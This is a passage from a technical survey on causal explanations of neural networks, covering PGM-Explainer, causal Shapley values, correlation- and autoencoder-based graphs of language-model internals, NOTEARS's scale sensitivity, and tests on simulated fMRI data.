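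Nobody checked the arrows for birds and X-rays by changing the pictures, although Sani and colleagues describe two cases where such a check was informative. In one, Google's image-labelling service labelled a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun", but the label became "monocular" after someone crudely recoloured the skin light beige. In the other, researchers compared photographs of the same skin lesions with and without violet markings and found that the markings strongly affected whether a commercial network classified a lesion as cancer. Convincing edits to a wing or a lung would be harder to make, but they would test the network directly.

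### A Shapley value that vanishes

The paper also gives an example in which omitting a concept spoils a different kind of explanation. The previous section mentioned the result, and the calculation shows where it comes from. The network's score is

Ŷ = μ0 Z1 Z3 + μ1 Z1 + μ2 Z2

and the three concepts are correlated because they share causes. As in SHAP, the credit for Z1 is an average over the orders of revealing the concepts. Consider a picture in which Z1 happens to equal its average. The terms μ1 Z1 and μ2 Z2 then contribute nothing to the credit for Z1, so only the product matters.

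If one reveals Z1 before Z3, the expected product changes from E[Z1 Z3] to E[Z1] E[Z3], a drop equal to the covariance of Z1 and Z3. If one reveals Z3 first, revealing Z1 changes nothing. Each order is equally likely, so the correct value is

−½ μ0 Cov(Z1, Z3)

With μ0 = 1 and a covariance of 0.5, this is −0.25. An analyst who has not recorded Z3 and adjusts only for Z2 gets

(z1 − E[Z1]) (μ0 z3 + μ1)

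where z1 and z3 are the values in this picture. This is zero whenever z1 is average. The analyst would report that Z1 played no part in the prediction. Sani and colleagues use the example to argue that Shapley values which take causal relations into account can still mislead if a confounder is missing. FCI would at least allow for the missing concept, though it does not say how much credit each recorded concept deserves.

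### Randomising the input

A graph neural network takes as input a graph, such as a set of accounts that rate each other, with a list of features for each node. Each layer updates a node's features using those of the node's neighbours. The network may output a class for every node or one class for the whole graph. *PGM-Explainer* (Vu and Thai, 2020) explains such predictions one at a time with a Bayesian network, which is a DAG together with the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes.

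1. The program goes through the nodes and, with probability p, replaces a node's features with the average over all nodes. It runs the network on the altered graph and records which predictions changed significantly. It does this between 400 and 4,000 times, depending on the dataset.
2. It tests pairs of variables for dependence and keeps those that depend most strongly on the target, up to a chosen maximum.
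3. It searches for the DAG with the best BIC score by hill climbing, which means changing one arrow at a time for as long as the score improves.

The theory behind step 2 uses the Markov blanket of the target, the smallest set of variables that makes the target independent of all the others. In a DAG, these are the target's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Vu and Thai assume that the data have a perfect map, a DAG that implies exactly the independences in the distribution. This assumption combines the Markov condition with faithfulness. Under it, they prove that pairwise tests alone can find a set containing the whole blanket, which avoids the much larger samples that conditional tests require.

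The guarantee can fail in two ways. Suppose a prediction changes if the program alters exactly one of two nodes, but not if it alters both. With p = 1/2, neither alteration alone correlates with the change, as in the earlier parity example, so step 2 can discard both nodes. The limit on the number of variables can also remove blanket members that the pairwise tests found.

### Which of its arrows mean something

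When the network classifies whole graphs, each variable in the explanation other than the target records whether the program altered a particular node. The program decides which nodes to alter by independent coin flips before it runs the network. If altering a node correlates with a change in the prediction, beyond what chance would produce, the alteration must affect the prediction. An arrow from the alteration to the prediction is therefore as well supported as one from a randomised trial, without assuming faithfulness or causal sufficiency.

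The experiment's design guarantees that the other possible arrows are false. An arrow between two alterations can only be a sampling error, because the coin flips are independent. An arrow from the prediction to an alteration would run backwards in time. If two or more alterations affect the prediction, the prediction is an unshielded collider, so the BIC search should find the right directions with enough data. If only one does, both directions have the same score and the search picks one arbitrarily.

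Vu and Thai offer an optional rule, the no-child constraint, which forbids arrows out of the target. For whole-graph classification the rule is correct background knowledge, but they recommend it because the resulting graph is easier to read and calculate with.

Node classification is much less clear, because the program gives each node a single variable whose four possible values combine whether the program altered the node and whether the node's prediction changed. Altering node A may change the prediction for node C, and altering C may change the prediction for A. A DAG allows only one arrow between A and C, so it cannot show both effects. Using separate variables for alterations and predictions would solve this, because every arrow would then run from an alteration to a prediction.

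The following example from Vu and Thai shows how much the constraint can change such a graph. The target is the prediction for node C in a group of five nodes.

| Version | Arrows |
|---|---|
| Without the constraint | B → C, B → D, D → E, C → A, E → A |
| With the constraint | B → C, B → D, D → E, A → C, E → A, B → A, E → C |

In the constrained graph, the arrow between A and C is reversed, and two arrows have been added so that the graph can still represent the same distribution. The data and the network are unchanged. If all four values of each variable occur, the first graph needs 87 free probabilities and the constrained graph needs 267. Conveniently, the target's direct causes in the constrained graph, A, B and E, are exactly its Markov blanket. But a reader who took the arrows to describe how the network works would draw opposite conclusions about A and C from the two graphs.

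The probabilities in these graphs also need careful reading, because they describe conditioning on a variable, and setting it could have a different effect. In another example, the fitted graph gives node E a 47.2% chance of receiving a certain label, which rises to 65.8% given the value of node A's variable, and that value includes the prediction for A. Neither node's final prediction affects the other's, since both are outputs of the same run, so part of the increase may reflect alterations that affect both.

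### What the benchmarks measured

Vu and Thai compared their program with a version of SHAP for graphs and with GNNExplainer, an earlier program that looks for the part of the input graph most informative about a prediction. In the synthetic tests, small groups of nodes with a fixed shape are attached to a larger graph. A node's label depends on its position in its group, and the right explanation is the set of nodes in that group. The Bitcoin tests use real ratings between traders, and an account in an explanation counts as wrong if it never rated the target or rated it negatively.

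| Test | PGM-Explainer | SHAP | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic dataset 1, accuracy | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.925 |
| Synthetic dataset 2, accuracy | 0.926 | 0.741 | 0.836 |
| Synthetic dataset 6, accuracy | 0.953 | 0.741 | 0.612 |
| Bitcoin-Alpha, precision of top 3 | 0.873 | 0.537 | 0.375 |
| Bitcoin-OTC, precision of top 3 | 0.833 | 0.607 | 0.385 |

GNNExplainer's figures for the first two datasets come from its own paper. When Vu and Thai ran it with its default settings, they got only 0.729 and 0.750. They designed dataset 6 so that no single neighbour reveals a node's label, and the large gap there supports their claim that their program handles interactions between nodes better than the other methods. Ten people also rated explanations of 48 correctly classified handwritten digits on a scale from 0 to 10, and they rated the program's explanations much higher than those from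 SHAP and a simple gradient method.

All of these tests score only the list of nodes, so the results would be the same if every arrow pointed the other way. The synthetic tests also compare the explanation with the rule that produced the labels, which the network may not follow exactly. Vu and Thai noticed that some networks could classify a node without using its whole group. An explanation that correctly left out the unused nodes would get a lower accuracy score, so they also report precision for shorter lists.

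### Two related surrogates

LINDA-BN, which Catarina Moreira and colleagues published in 2021, applies a similar method to tabular data. It generates artificial records around the case being explained, runs the model on them, fits a Bayesian network to the results and shows the prediction's Markov blanket. If the artificial inputs vary independently, a dependence between an input and the prediction is an effect of the input, as it is for PGM-Explainer on whole graphs. The search may still draw some arrows from the prediction to the inputs, which an analyst should reverse. The analyst should also not read arrows between inputs as facts about patients or customers, because LINDA-BN generated the records.

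DiConStruct, by Ricardo Moreira and colleagues (2024), trains a second model to imitate a network's score. This second model contains an SCM over human concepts, and the graph among the concepts must be supplied, for example by an expert or a causal discovery program. Users can set a concept in the SCM and see how the second model's score changes. But two such models built on Markov-equivalent concept graphs could have equally high fidelity on recorded cases and still disagree about the effect of setting a concept.

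### Shapley values for every graph in the class

Some researchers fit a graph to the input features alone and use it to explain a model they can already run. Heskes, Sijben and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, start from a known causal graph of the features. Revealing a set S of features means setting them by intervention in the world that produced the data, so any features downstream of them change as well. The expected output is then

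v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

where x_S stands for the values of those features in the case to be explained. The credits then follow from v as in SHAP. They can include indirect effects, which the method can report separately from the direct ones.

The causal graph is usually unknown, so Roos, Gerwinn and colleagues (*Improving Local Explainability by Learning Causal Graphs from Data*, 2026) learn a Markov equivalence class from observational data and compute causal Shapley values across its members. Each feature gets a list of possible values instead of a single number. Maathuis and colleagues report a causal effect for every graph in the class, and this method extends their idea to the credit each feature gets for an individual prediction.

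An example of such a list uses the three Gaussian variables A, B and C from the section on Markov equivalence, whose correlations are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. Suppose a network takes all three as inputs and outputs C, and the case to explain has A = B = C = 1. The output is 1 above its average, so the credits must add up to 1.

| Graph of the features | Credit for A | Credit for B | Credit for C |
|---|---|---|---|
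| A → B → C | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| C → B → A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A ← B → C | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

In the chain, revealing A first raises the expected output by 0.4, because setting A raises C through B. In the other two graphs, setting A does not affect C.

The network ignores A and B, so all of the variation comes from uncertainty about how the features affect one another in the world. If we instead set the network's inputs directly, as Janzing and colleagues recommend, C gets all the credit in every row. Causal Shapley values measure how much a feature would contribute to the prediction if changing it also changed the features it affects. A loan applicant who wants to know what to change in real life may well prefer these values.

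Computing every row separately is slow when a class is large. Roos and colleagues propose two faster methods, both of which use the fact that some graphs in the class imply the same distribution after an intervention. In the small example, the fork implies the same distribution as the reversed chain when A is set, and the same distribution as the chain when B is set.

On synthetic and real data, they found that their explanations matched the true causal effects better than those of Shapley methods that ignore causal relations. In most settings this held on average even when the program had learned the wrong equivalence class. An explanation can still be poor in a particular case. The average of the three rows above is 0.04, 0.14 and 0.81, which is closer to the truth than giving C all the credit if the true graph is the fork. If it is the reversed chain, giving C all the credit is exactly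 right.

Other methods handle an unknown graph differently. *Causal SHAP* (2025) also learns a graph with PC, then uses the set of possible effects from the CPDAG. In a survey of extensions, Bucur (2025) mentions one study that compared three plausible partial graphs and another that used a version of LiNGAM to get a single complete graph.

Asking an expert may take less work. *Quantifying a Causal Effect from a CPDAG with Targeted Exogenous Causal Knowledge* (Hadj Ali, Le Biannic and Wuillemin) shows that only some undirected edges matter for a given effect, and ranks them by how useful it would be to know their direction. To find the effect of A on C above, it is enough to ask about the edge between A and B. If the expert says A → B, then B → C follows, since B is not a collider, and the effect is 0.4. If the expert says B → A, the effect is zero whichever way the other edge points, but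 the credit for B would still be undecided.

Hadj Ali and colleagues also explain when a partial dependence plot has a causal interpretation. Such a plot shows the average prediction when one input takes the same chosen value in every record and the other inputs keep their recorded values. Interpreting the plot as a description of the network requires no causal graph. However, it shows the input's effect on the real outcome only if the model is accurate and the other inputs remove all confounding and include nothing that this input affects.

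Even for prediction, the causal relations among features can change the sign of an attribution. If one of the known features is a collider, a feature with no relation to the outcome may appear important. Martin and Haufe (2026) use causal information to remove this effect in *cc-Shapley*. When they did, some of the associations they had found with observational Shapley values disappeared or reversed.

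### The same network on different data

One way to compare these designs is to keep the network fixed and ask whether the explanation would change if the data came from a different population.

| Design | What it can show about the network | What depends on the data or on convention |
|---|---|---|
| FCI on concepts and predictions | That some recorded concepts are not causes of the prediction, if its assumptions hold | Whether a concept acts directly or through other concepts |
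| PGM-Explainer, whole graphs | That altering a node changes the prediction for this input | Nothing in the arrows from alterations to the prediction |
| PGM-Explainer, single nodes | Which nodes are related to the prediction | The direction of the arrows between nodes |
| DiConStruct | How well an imitation reproduces the network's scores | The graph of concepts and the effects calculated from it |
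| Causal Shapley values across a class | The network's part in each value, since one can run it on any input | The graph of features, and so the spread of the values |

FCI's results depend on both the network and the process that produced its pictures. If triangles were independent of the bars in a new set of pictures, the edge between triangles and predictions would vanish, even though the classifier would be the same. PGM-Explainer's randomised arrows would not change, because the program starts from one input and makes its own variation. They would depend on p and on using the average as the replacement value, and they hold only near that input.

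The shapes experiment could have included a randomised test with little extra work. To train the shape detector, Sani and colleagues had already made 2,500 pictures in which each shape appeared at random, independently of the others, with probability one half. On pictures like these, any correlation between a shape and the prediction is an effect of the shape. Their classifier should predict 1 for half of the pictures with a vertical bar and for none of those without one, while triangles should make no difference. A classifier that ignored vertical bars would predict 1 equally often with and without them, so this test would distinguish the two classifiers for which FCI returns the same graph. The wing shape of a gull in an existing photograph can't be randomised, so the same test of the bird classifier would require edited or synthetic pictures.

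## Graphs fitted to recorded activations

An analyst who records a network's activations knows which layer each one came from, and the order of the layers fixes the direction of some arrows in advance. Published graphs of activations make little use of this. Some have no arrows, and one presented with strong causal claims has arrows only between features of the same layer, where the layer order gives no direction.

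### Correlated neurons

In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) borrow a method from brain imaging, where researchers call two regions functionally connected if their activity rises and falls together. They feed a language model a text of 256 to 1,024 tokens and record the activation of every neuron in one layer at each token. The edge between two neurons is the Pearson correlation of their activations across the tokens. Each text therefore has its own graph, an n × n table of correlations for a layer of n neurons.

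A probe, a small model trained for this task, then takes this table of correlations as input and predicts the language model's perplexity on the text. Perplexity is high when the language model gave low probability to the tokens that came next. There were about 10,000 pairs of graph and perplexity for each language model, with a fifth held back for testing. On GPT-2, the better of two probes explained 91% of the variance in perplexity from the correlations, compared with 40% from the activations themselves. Results for two other small models were similar. With only the strongest 1% of edges, the probes still explained more than 60% of the variance.

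The correlations hold a lot of information about how well a model is predicting a text, but they do not show the direction of influence, because a correlation is symmetric. The recordings look like time series, but their order does not reveal the direction either, because a layer's state at one token does not affect the same layer's state at the next. The model computes the next state from the layer below, at that token and earlier ones. A layer can influence its own later states only when the model writes its own text, through the chosen word. That does not apply here, because these texts came from a fixed collection.

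Zheng and colleagues also intervened on five Qwen2.5 models by setting 1% of the neurons in a middle layer to zero, then measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Zeroing random neurons reduced accuracy by less than 1%. Zeroing the hubs, the neurons with the strongest connections in the correlation graph, reduced it by 45.4% in the smallest model and 69.8% in the largest, more than zeroing the most active neurons did. Zheng and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the models use their topology.

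The experiment shows that the hubs matter to the output, but it doesn't test any edge, because nobody set one neuron's activation and measured the effect on its neighbour. Setting a neuron would not have changed a neighbour in the same layer during a single pass over a fixed text. A feature of the text that many neurons respond to could explain both the correlations and the hubs' importance.

### Functional networks

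Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, also start from brain imaging but look for groups of neurons instead of pairs. Their tool is independent component analysis (ICA), which treats the recorded signals X as mixtures of hidden sources S:

X = AS

ICA chooses sources that are as statistically independent as possible. The table A records how strongly each source shows up in each neuron, and the neurons with large values for one source form a functional network.

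To test whether such networks recur, Liu and colleagues pooled 100 texts from each of four datasets (news, encyclopedia entries, mathematics and code) to get ten template networks. They then analysed another 100 texts one at a time and counted the networks that resembled a template. Two networks counted as similar if the neurons they shared made up more than 20% of all the neurons in either. GPT-2 had matches for 39 of the 40 combinations of template and dataset, but the much larger ChatGLM3-6B had matches for only 6. Liu and colleagues suggest that functions are divided more finely in larger models, so ten components from a short text are too few. That may be right, but the evidence for recurring networks is still much weaker in the larger model.

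The ablation results are striking. GPT-2, trained to sort news articles by topic, had an accuracy of 0.861.

| Neurons masked, out of 9,216 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Network 5 (36 neurons) | 0.575 |
| Network 9 (15 neurons) | 0.675 |
| Network 7 (15 neurons) | 0.848 |
| Network 10 (72 neurons) | 0.847 |
| All ten networks (under 2%) | 0.556 |
| A random 15% | 0.849 |

Some of these small groups are clearly important to the task and others hardly matter. The random control is an imperfect match because most neurons in the functional networks are in the deeper layers. In the two larger models, masking ten networks often reduced accuracy to zero, even on a test with two possible answers, where guessing would get about half right. Those models had stopped producing usable answers, so the result is weak evidence about any particular skill.

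None of this yields arrows between the networks, and ICA is poorly suited to finding them because it picks components to be independent. The program calculates each source as a weighted sum of the neurons' values, so a source need not correspond to anything that GPT-2 computes, even though the equation X = AS might suggest arrows from sources to neurons.

*NeurFlow* (2025) builds a tree for each class that a classifier can predict. The nodes are groups of neurons that encode the same concept, and the edge weights measure interactions between groups.

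### Implications between neurons

The arrows in *Neuron Dependency Graphs* (Hu and Tian, 2022) stand for logical implications. Hu and Tian reduce each neuron to on or off and draw an arrow from one neuron to another if the second is almost always on when the first is. In a network that sorts handwritten digits into even and odd, for example, neuron 31 is on whenever neuron 28 is. A node can also stand for a neuron being off or the network predicting a class, so an arrow can show that neuron 26 is off when this network predicts "even".

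Implications like these hold up well on new data, and Hu and Tian found them in image, text and code models. But "A implies B" is equivalent to "not B implies not A", so each arrow from A to B could equally well be drawn from not B to not A. Neither arrow describes the effect of switching a neuron on.

Suppose A is on for 20% of images and B for 60%, and B is on whenever A is. Three systems could produce exactly these data:

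- A switches B on. B is on if A is on or if an independent coin U comes up heads, with probability 1/2.
- A needs B. A is on only if B is on and an independent coin V, with probability 1/3, comes up heads.
- Both respond to brightness, a number spread evenly between 0 and 1. A turns on above 0.8 and B above 0.4.

| System | Chance that B is on under do(A = on) | Chance that A is on under do(B = off) |
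|---|---|---|
| A switches B on | 1 | 0.2 |
| A needs B | 0.6 | 0 |
| Both respond to brightness | 0.6 | 0.2 |

All three systems yield the arrow A → B, although A has no effect on B in two of them. Hu and Tian's own results include a stronger example, implications between neurons in two separately trained models. A neuron in one model cannot influence a neuron in the other, so these arrows must come from the images that both models received, or from whatever those images have in common.

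Hu and Tian checked their graphs by changing the network. To make a digit classifier predict "2", they found the neurons whose activity implies that class, then the neurons implied by those, and switched them on. They report that such interventions produce the intended class, and conclude that the graph is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that interventions on the graph and on the network have matching results.

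This test is much better evidence than accuracy on recorded data, but it supports only the link from a set of neurons to a class. The arrows between neurons were used to choose the set, and switching on all its members together doesn't show whether any of them would have switched on another. A list of neurons that merely tend to be active for the digit 2 might pass the same test.

### Causal Concept Graphs

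Single neurons often have no clear meaning, so many researchers now prefer sparse autoencoder features. Mueller and colleagues class these autoencoders as correlational because training finds directions that reconstruct the activations well, whether or not the network uses them. An analyst can then establish a feature's effect by changing it in the network, but graphs built from such interventions need separate treatment.

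Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, instead learn the arrows from recorded feature values. They want to know which concepts interact, and in what order, when a language model reasons. Their model is GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, and their questions come from three reasoning benchmarks, ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA. For each benchmark they take 300 examples and go through three stages:

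1. They record the residual stream at layer 12, average it over the tokens of the prompt, and train an autoencoder to rewrite the resulting 1,024 numbers as 256 features. Exactly 13 features are active for each prompt.
2. They keep the 64 features that are active most often and fit a linear model in which each feature is a weighted sum of the others. Penalties push most weights to zero and discourage loops.
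3. They score the graph by "ablating" features that have many outgoing arrows and comparing the effect with that of ablating random features.

If C is the table of feature values, with a row per prompt and a column per feature, the second stage looks for the table of weights W that minimises

‖C − CW‖² + 0.02 × (sum of the absolute weights) + 0.05 × h(W)

The last term, h(W), is zero only if the graph has no loops. The three finished graphs have 226, 260 and 234 of the 4,032 possible arrows, and their h(W) values are between 0.0005 and 0.0006. Meherab and colleagues regard these values as effectively zero, but two features that point at each other with weights of 0.15 add only (0.15 × 0.15)², or about 0.0005, to h(W). The scoring formula counts any weight above 0.01 as an arrow, so h(W) values this small do not rule out a loop with weights well above that threshold.

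In the main result, the full method had a Causal Fidelity Score of 5.654, compared with 1.032 for random features, 2.479 for features chosen for high activation, and 3.382 for features chosen for high variance. All three differences from the full method were highly significant, with five random seeds on each of three datasets.

### An intervention that never reaches GPT-2

The score rests on an "ablation effect" for each feature i. The formula takes the fitted model's predictions CW, sets feature i to zero, recalculates the predictions for the features that i points to, and averages the changes. The prediction for feature j is a sum of terms, and only one of them, W_ij × c_i, involves feature i. Removing it gives

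effect of i = (sum of i's values over the prompts) × (average weight on i's outgoing arrows)

If a feature's values add up to 40 and its outgoing arrows have an average weight of 0.2, its effect is 8. Both numbers are already in the tables C and W, so the effect can be calculated without running GPT-2, and it would be the same even if GPT-2 ignored the feature. Meherab and colleagues say the do-operator inspired this procedure, but here it acts on the surrogate.

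Erasing one feature would not affect the others in GPT-2, and no experiment is needed to show this. The autoencoder computes all 256 features from one vector at layer 12, and features in the same layer cannot affect one another within a pass. Erasing one could change the measured value of another only if someone ran the autoencoder again on the edited vector, and that change would come from the autoencoder, not GPT-2. None of the 720 arrows in the three graphs corresponds to an effect in GPT-2, and hidden common causes in lower layers are enough to explain the correlations behind them.

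The way the score compares features is a separate problem. It pairs each of 20 well-connected features with a random one and divides the well-connected feature's effect by the random feature's. To avoid dividing by zero, it replaces any effect below 0.001 with 0.001, and it caps the ratio at 10. A random feature with no outgoing arrows has an effect of zero, so its pair nearly always scores 10. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that this happens often. If 40% of pairs scored 10 and the rest averaged 2.5, the overall score would be 5.5, close to the published one.

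The paper describes its score as a lower bound because of the cap, and suggests choosing the random features only from those with outgoing arrows. But that change would remove the pairs that score 10 for lack of an arrow, so the score might well fall. The random baseline is also puzzling. If 40% of features had no outgoing arrows, 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of random pairs would hit the cap of 10, which alone would bring the baseline to 2.4. The reported baseline is 1.032 on all three datasets, even though their graphs differ.

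A high score therefore shows that features with many arrows in W have larger effects in W than features with few or none. This is nearly true by definition, which is why it holds for every seed.

Meherab and colleagues list several limits themselves:

- The model is linear, although a transformer's computation is not.
- All features come from one layer, while reasoning probably spans several.
- They tested only GPT-2 Medium.
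- Their comparison methods are simplified. The one named after ROME, a technique for locating facts inside a network, ranks features by variance and omits ROME's own tracing procedure.
- A bug in calculating correlations spoiled one of their ablation studies.

They also warn against treating the graphs as complete explanations. The single-layer limit is more serious than the list suggests, because it means the arrows cannot describe effects within a pass. They find the LogiQA graph the most chain-like and connect this with step-by-step deduction, but by their own count the LogiQA prompts contain almost no words, because that dataset stores its context in separate fields. If GPT-2 received the prompts in that form, it had hardly anything to deduce from.

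### Arrows that depend on the units

Even if the variables really did influence one another, the same fitting method could still get the arrows wrong, for a reason unrelated to neural networks. The method is a continuous structure learner, which treats the whole graph as a table of weights and improves it by gradient descent. NOTEARS (2018) was the first such method, and DAGMA is a later one. Meherab and colleagues cite DAGMA as their model, but the loop penalty in their formula is the one that *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery* (Kaiser and Sipos, 2021) gives for NOTEARS. Both methods normally score a graph by least squares, meaning the total variance its equations leave unexplained.

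*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) shows what this does with two variables. Suppose A has variance 1 and B is A plus noise of variance 1, so B has variance 2. The graph A → B leaves unexplained all of A's variance and the part of B's variance that A does not predict, for a total of 1 + 1 = 2. The graph B → A leaves 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so least squares selects A → B, which is correct. Recording A in units half the size doubles its values and multiplies its variance by four.

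| Scale | Cost of A → B | Cost of B → A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | A → B |
| A doubled | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 | B → A |
| Both rescaled to variance 1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | tie |

With two variables, the arrow always runs from the lower variance to the higher one. The causal system is the same in every row.

Researchers might have noticed this sooner if variance in simulated test data did not tend to grow along the causal order. It grows because each variable in a typical simulation combines variation from its causes with noise of its own. Reisach and colleagues measure this pattern with "varsortability", the share of directed paths that start at a variable with lower variance than the one they end at. It averaged above 0.94 in their simulations, which followed common practice. They also wrote a deliberately simple program that sorts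 the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. On the raw data, the program did about as well as NOTEARS. After they rescaled every variable to variance 1, both the program and NOTEARS did far worse. In a real dataset on proteins, varsortability was 0.57, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Kaiser and Sipos found the same weakness in a system of four variables. NOTEARS came close to the true graph on the original data but reversed an arrow once the variables had equal variance, while LiNGAM found the same graph both times. Multiplying one variable by larger and larger factors also changed it from a cause of the others to an effect of them in NOTEARS's graph. They conclude that methods like NOTEARS are unsuitable for finding causes in real data.

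This is a serious worry for features of a sparse autoencoder, because their scale is partly a matter of convention. Doubling a feature's activations and halving its decoder weights leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Meherab and colleagues observe that highly active concepts can lie downstream of the "true drivers" that their graph identifies. A least-squares fit tends to put high-variance variables downstream anyway, so the observation may reflect the scoring rule.

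### The replies

Other researchers dispute the explanation but not the sensitivity to scale. Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, give an example in which variance grows along the causal order and least squares still picks the wrong graph. A causes B with weight 0.5 and C with weight 1, B causes C with weight 0.5, and the noise variances are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The variances of A, B and C are therefore 0.5, 1.125 and about 1.53. The true graph leaves 2 units of variance unexplained, while reversing the arrow between B and C leaves only 1.92. NOTEARS returned the wrong graph in all 100 simulations.

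They argue that the important condition is equal or nearly equal noise variances, which the theory behind least squares requires. Rescaling the variables can make these variances very unequal. In simulated graphs of 50 variables that started with equal noise variances, rescaling every variable to variance 1 made the largest noise variance about 2,000 times the smallest.

Estimating each noise variance separately in the likelihood removes the assumption of equal noise, but the search then tends to get stuck in local optima. On one set of simulated graphs with 50 variables, Ng and colleagues found that a program of this kind made about 120 edge errors, compared with 50 for an empty graph and fewer than two for PC.

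Deng, Bello and colleagues (2024), in *Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning*, combine the likelihood with a penalty that favours sparse graphs. They prove that for Gaussian variables the resulting score no longer depends on scale. Under faithfulness, the best-scoring graphs all belong to the true graph's Markov equivalence class. In the two-variable example, A → B and B → A therefore score equally whatever the units, so the new score no longer favours a false direction but does not identify the true one. Some of these researchers also developed DAGMA, which the paper lists among the programs that use least squares by default.

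These replies do not justify arrows between features in the same layer, because they apply to variables with independent noise terms and no hidden common causes. A network's activations generally have neither property. A score that does not depend on the units of measurement would at least prevent the variances from determining the arrows' directions.

### Patterns that interventions did not bear out

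A graph over activations is more plausible when the architecture passes one variable to the next, as in latent reasoning models. An ordinary language model reasons by writing out words, each of which becomes part of its next input. A latent reasoning model instead feeds an internal state, called a continuous thought, back in as input. The first thought comes before the second and can influence it, so any arrow between them must point from the first to the second. The thoughts may still not do what they appear to do.

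Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested two patterns that earlier researchers had read as reasoning. The first came from Coconut, a latent reasoning model, on puzzles that require following links between concepts. Its early thoughts seemed to hold several candidate concepts at once, and later ones put increasing probability on those that led to the answer. This resembles breadth-first search, in which a program explores all the nearest options before moving further out. The second came from CODI, another latent reasoning model, on arithmetic problems. Words decoded from its thoughts often matched the intermediate results of a written solution, as if the model were using a scratchpad.

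The controls were trained versions of GPT-2 small. One followed Coconut's training schedule but had fixed, learned tokens in place of the thoughts, so no internal state was fed back. It showed the same search pattern. Keeping the feedback but disturbing the training schedule reversed the pattern. On arithmetic, the control without feedback produced even more matches with the written solutions than CODI did.

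They also removed the thoughts from the trained models and measured accuracy again.

| Model | Link puzzles | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, disturbed schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| No feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

The search pattern appeared in Coconut's thoughts on the link puzzles, where the model did equally well without them. On arithmetic, Coconut relied heavily on its thoughts, but they did not show the search pattern. An analyst who drew the thoughts as a chain leading to the answer would have had every arrow pointing the right way, but might still have described a route that the model did not need on the link puzzles.

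Coconut may use its thoughts even if it does not need them, since another route may take over when they are removed. Aswal and colleagues checked this by copying thoughts from a run on one puzzle into a run on another. On the link puzzles, this did nothing to restore the first puzzle's answer. They then amplified the directions within each thought to which the model's error was most sensitive. With strong amplification, Coconut changed its answers more often than when they amplified random directions. They conclude that a thought's influence is a matter of degree. However, they amplified by factors of up to 100, and they caution that such interventions can push a model into states it would not normally reach.

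## Tests of inferred graphs on systems whose wiring is known

Neuroscientists have tried to infer connections from recorded activity since at least the 1960s, usually with no way to check the results. Some have therefore tested their methods on simulated brains, and in one case on a computer chip, where they know every connection. These systems differ from transformers, but some of the methods' errors have causes that are also present in transformers.

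### Simulated brain scans

Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, which rises a few seconds after neurons become active. Smith and colleagues (2011) simulated scans of networks with 5 to 50 brain regions under 28 conditions and tested 38 ways of inferring the connections. According to *NetSim*, the Oxford FMRIB group's summary of the study, partial correlation and several programs that fit Bayesian networks were among the methods that were good at detecting which regions were connected.

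Finding the direction of a connection was harder. Patel's τ, which is based on asymmetries in when two regions are active, did best. *Learning Effective Connectivity Network Structure from fMRI Data* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reports its accuracy as nearly 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Methods that relied on time order did very poorly. The simulator settings described in *Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series* (Sanchez-Romero, Ramsey and colleagues, 2019) suggest why. One region influenced another after about 50 milliseconds. But the delay of the blood response varied between regions with a standard deviation of half a second, and the original scans were three seconds apart, so an effect could easily show up before its cause.

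Other researchers soon got better results from the same simulations. Ramsey, Hanson and Glymour (2011), in *Multi-subject search correctly identifies causal connections and most causal directions*, pooled the scans of several subjects and used non-Gaussian features of the signal to find directions. In most conditions, nearly all the connections they reported were real, more than 90% of their arrows were correct, and they found more than 80% of the true arrows. They say the larger sample was not the only reason for the improvement. Sanchez-Romero and colleagues add that a filter in the original study had removed much of the non-Gaussianity that such methods need. With a gentler filter and pooled sessions, several methods got more than 80% of their arrows right, even on networks with feedback.

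Newer programs score higher, but not all of these scores show how well a program infers direction. On the simulation with 50 regions, the method in *A Functional Data Method for Causal Dynamic Network Modeling of Task-Related fMRI* had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.55 for Patel's τ. The AUC is the chance that a real arrow gets a higher score than a false one. Suppose 50 regions have 50 one-way connections. Of the 2,450 possible arrows, 50 are real and only 50 are real arrows reversed. A program that detected every connection but gave both directions the same score would have an AUC of about 0.99.

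The area under the precision-recall curve is a stricter test, because the same program would score only 0.5 on it. Over 27 of the simulations, the method in *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference* (2026) averages 0.90 on this measure and an AUC of 0.96. These scores are good evidence that statistical programs can now find most directions in these simulated scans.

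The finding about choosing variables is the one that carries over to transformers. Someone who records a transformer's activations does not face blurred signals or slow scans, and already knows the direction of any arrow between layers. FMRIB calls the use of inaccurately drawn brain regions "extremely damaging" to the inferred network. The chain A → B → C from the section on Markov equivalence, with correlations of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, shows one way this can happen. If the analyst records an equal mixture of B and an unrelated signal instead of B, conditioning on the mixture only reduces the correlation between A and C to 0.26. PC then draws a false line between A and C, and more data does not remove it. A feature that mixes two of a network's variables would cause the same error.

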